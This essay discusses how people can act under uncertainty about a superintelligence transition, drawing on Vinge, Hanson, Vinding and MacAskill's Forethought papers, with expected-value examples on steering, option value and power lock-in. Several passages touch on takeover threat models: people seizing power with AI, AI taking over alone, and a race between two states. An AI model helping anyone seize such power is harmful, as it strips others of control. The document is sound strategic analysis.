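Anders Sandberg complained that many discussions of the singularity ended once somebody said that nobody could predict anything beyond it. He compared this to believers who settle a question by calling it the will of God. He also thought the idea made people feel helpless, because many saw the singularity as all-powerful and inevitable. Hanson repeated the complaint in 1998, writing that the word "unknowable" had become a "mental block" for many people who might otherwise think seriously about the future, and that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked those who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans instead. Vinding similarly worries that the chimpanzee analogy leads people to distrust existing theories and trends.

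Sandberg and Hanson were describing enthusiasts they knew, and the people who wrote commentaries on Vinge's essay had plainly not stopped thinking. Vinge replied that if the take-off was "soft", meaning slow, speculating about superhumans was "a matter of life and death". He liked to think in scenarios because he could use them to work out which signs to watch for and which strategies were safest. For example, he expected progress to stall if engineers kept trying to determine everything their largest systems did. He thought a singularity was likely if they turned to methods closer to biology, with less predictable results. Neural networks, which developers train instead of writing line by line, are a good example of such methods. So Vinge had identified a useful sign to watch for, even though he believed the world after a singularity was unknowable.

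Oddly, he stressed the slow case even though he expected a very fast transition. He hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. In a slow transition, people could do some of their thinking along the way. If it took a weekend, only the thinking people had already done could affect it. Speculating in advance therefore seems more urgent if the change will be fast, unless nothing people do beforehand can affect the result.

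### Which way to push

Vinge argued in his 1993 essay that people could affect how the singularity turned out, even though he thought competition would make it impossible to prevent, if it was possible at all. He noted that small things can trigger even the largest avalanche, and that the people who start the singularity have some freedom to set its initial conditions. He added that the right nudge might not be clear.

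Vinge's own proposals show the difficulty. He had hoped that enhancing human intelligence would be clearly safer than building a separate machine, because humans would take part in the change. But enhanced individuals might form a "rather sinister elite", and evolution has left people inclined to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder. Vinge was sure only that people should consider enhancement, because it might give them more options.

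Being able to affect a result is not enough to steer it. The way someone throws a die determines which number comes up, but an ordinary player can't use this to roll more sixes. Suppose that a measure will change the chance of a good future by an amount *d*, and that people give it a probability *p* of raising that chance and 1 − *p* of lowering it. The expected change is

*pd* − (1 − *p*)*d* = (2*p* − 1)*d*.

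If people have no idea whether the measure will help or harm, *p* is one half and the expected change is zero, as Bostrom's argument implies. But if *p* is even slightly higher, the expected change is positive. With *p* at 0.55 and *d* at one percentage point, the expected gain is a tenth of a percentage point. If a bad future meant the death of everyone alive, that would be equivalent, in expectation, to saving about eight million people.

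Partial ignorance can also change which measure is best. A measure that would shift the odds by ten points, with a 51 per cent chance of shifting them the right way, has an expected gain of 0.2 points. One that would shift them by only one point, but with a 90 per cent chance of shifting them the right way, has an expected gain of 0.8 points.

These sums assume that people can put a number on *p*. *Cluelessness*, a summary of an argument debated among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, rejects that assumption. It argues that people are unaware of so many possible consequences that their estimates are too imprecise to compare any two actions. For instance, if people can say only that *p* is between 0.4 and 0.7, the expected effect of a one-point measure could be anywhere from −0.2 to +0.4 points, so they can't tell whether it is better than doing nothing.

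The objection is strongest when the aim is to improve the whole future for everyone. Someone who worried about nuclear war, and had never considered that a machine might have harmful goals, could want superintelligence as soon as possible, and that one new consideration might reverse their view. The objection is weaker when the question is whether people alive today will survive the next thirty years, because fewer unknown consequences have time to matter. It is also unclear how imprecise an estimate has to be before people should stop acting on it.

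Another reason for doubt is that the effects of any nudge may fade. The philosopher William MacAskill responds in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He accepts that history has been in constant flux, but compares it to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably and then settles. Rulers have always died, and their successors have wanted different things, but a government run by machines could keep copies of its original program and check later versions against them, so its values might never change.

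MacAskill thinks a short hold on power could become permanent. A government that is secure for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. If it had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage, it would have about a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of surviving 20 stages, which together would last roughly ten million years. This assumes that a government would be as likely to survive the later stages as the earlier ones, which is doubtful because each stage is twice as long as the last.

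If he is right, present choices could have very large and lasting effects. That increases *d*, but it isn't enough by itself to work out which choices would be better. MacAskill does give a reason to avoid one outcome. He thinks people who become dictators are more likely than others to be cruel, so a permanent dictatorship would probably be worse than most alternatives.

### Keeping choices open

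MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. He still thinks people should plan for one. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he suggests aiming for a state from which society could later reach a very good future, whatever that turned out to be. He compares this to a teenager who has no career in mind but knows a good education will keep many careers possible.

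One way to keep choices open is to give new laws an end date. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every law should expire after 19 years. It also describes Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the American-led project because the first terms were temporary. MacAskill suggests that a law could also expire after machines had done a certain amount of computing. That might be wise, because if technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a 20-year law would be in force through what would now be two centuries of change.

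Waiting is worthwhile only if people will learn something in the meantime. Imagine two irreversible policies, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing, with no way to tell them apart at present. Choosing now is worth 50 on average. If waiting costs 10 and has a probability *q* of revealing the better policy, it is worth

100*q* + 50(1 − *q*) − 10 = 40 + 50*q*,

which is more than 50 only if *q* is above 0.2. If superintelligence were permanently incomprehensible, people might learn very little by waiting, and *q* could be lower than that. Someone who accepts the chimpanzee analogy therefore has less reason to keep choices open than someone who thinks the ignorance is temporary, unless a more capable mind would be able to use the extra time.

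Waiting could also do great harm, because about 60 million people die each year and a superintelligence might be able to prevent many of those deaths. A country that slowed down alone might give its rival the lead. MacAskill acknowledges this problem, but thinks governments might cooperate because few leaders would welcome an economy that doubled every six months.

### Outcomes that are bad in most scenarios

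People can also look for outcomes that would be bad whatever a superintelligence turned out to be like. In 1998 Vinge described one in which two states each run a military programme to build a superhuman mind, and each believes that whoever finishes first will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and in the final hours both take enormous risks. Vinge thought this might cause human extinction. The danger comes from two frightened governments, so people can recognise it without knowing how the machines would think.

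MacAskill lists conditions that would help a society with almost any aim, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a low risk of catastrophe. He adapts the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that rational people want health and freedom of thought whatever else they want. Instrumental convergence applies the same reasoning to machines.

Few specific policies are as reliably good as these conditions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse discuss the proposal to combine all advanced AI work in one project. This would reduce the pressure to neglect safety to win a race, but it would also make it easier for a few people to seize power. Whether the proposal seems good depends on which danger is greater. Even a policy that does well in every scenario people have thought of could fail in one they haven't.

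### Leaving questions to more capable minds

If people know little and their successors will know much more, it may seem best to make sure that superintelligence is safe and let it work out the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this makes sense for some problems. For example, if AI will soon find new drugs far faster than chemists can, a laboratory that searches by hand today will mainly benefit patients in the years before AI overtakes its work.

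Other problems will arrive before superintelligence can help solve them. A politician or company head might use AI still well short of superintelligence to take control of a country. Superintelligence could not then restore the balance of power, because the people who had seized power would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger may come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, since it is easier for AI to help people who already have some power than to take over alone.

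Ignorance can be a reason to settle a question early. The United States and China could both gain by agreeing to share the benefits of superintelligence before either knows which will build it first. Suppose the value of resources to a country grows with their square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. A guaranteed fifth of everything is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a one-in-five chance of having it all is worth only 0.2. Once one country has won, it has little reason to make the deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such a promise would be very hard to make credible.

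Relying on successors is also harder if the chimpanzee analogy is right, because people could not check the reasoning behind the machine's advice. They would still have to decide whose questions it answered and whose interests it served. A superintelligence might advise them very well on this, but somebody has to choose its first instructions.

### One event or many institutions

Vinding worries that the chimpanzee analogy leads people to plan for the wrong thing. If they think a better brain explains nearly everything humans have achieved, they will expect one improved machine to have a similar effect and will concentrate on the moment it appears. He thinks they may then neglect cultural and institutional change, which he considers a large part of how humans became powerful. He argues that people who give too much weight to one set of risks must give too little to others, though he isn't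 recommending complacency about AI.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the kind of narrow attention he has in mind, reporting that many people who expect superintelligence think everything depends on whether its goals are safe. But these people may not have got that view from the chimpanzee analogy, since the arguments about a machine's goals do not rely on the analogy.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests a reply to Vinding, because its case for working on institutions starts from the expectation of very fast change. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. Machines might speed up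 research tenfold, but elections, treaties and court cases would still take months or years. A society that expected a sudden change would therefore need to repair its institutions beforehand.

People can take a single sudden event seriously without neglecting institutions, but how sudden they expect it to be should affect which institutions they work on first. If change is spread over decades, governments can try out rules for AI, see what goes wrong and amend them. If most of it happens within a year or two, the most important rules will be those already in force, especially those that determine who can give orders to the most capable machines.
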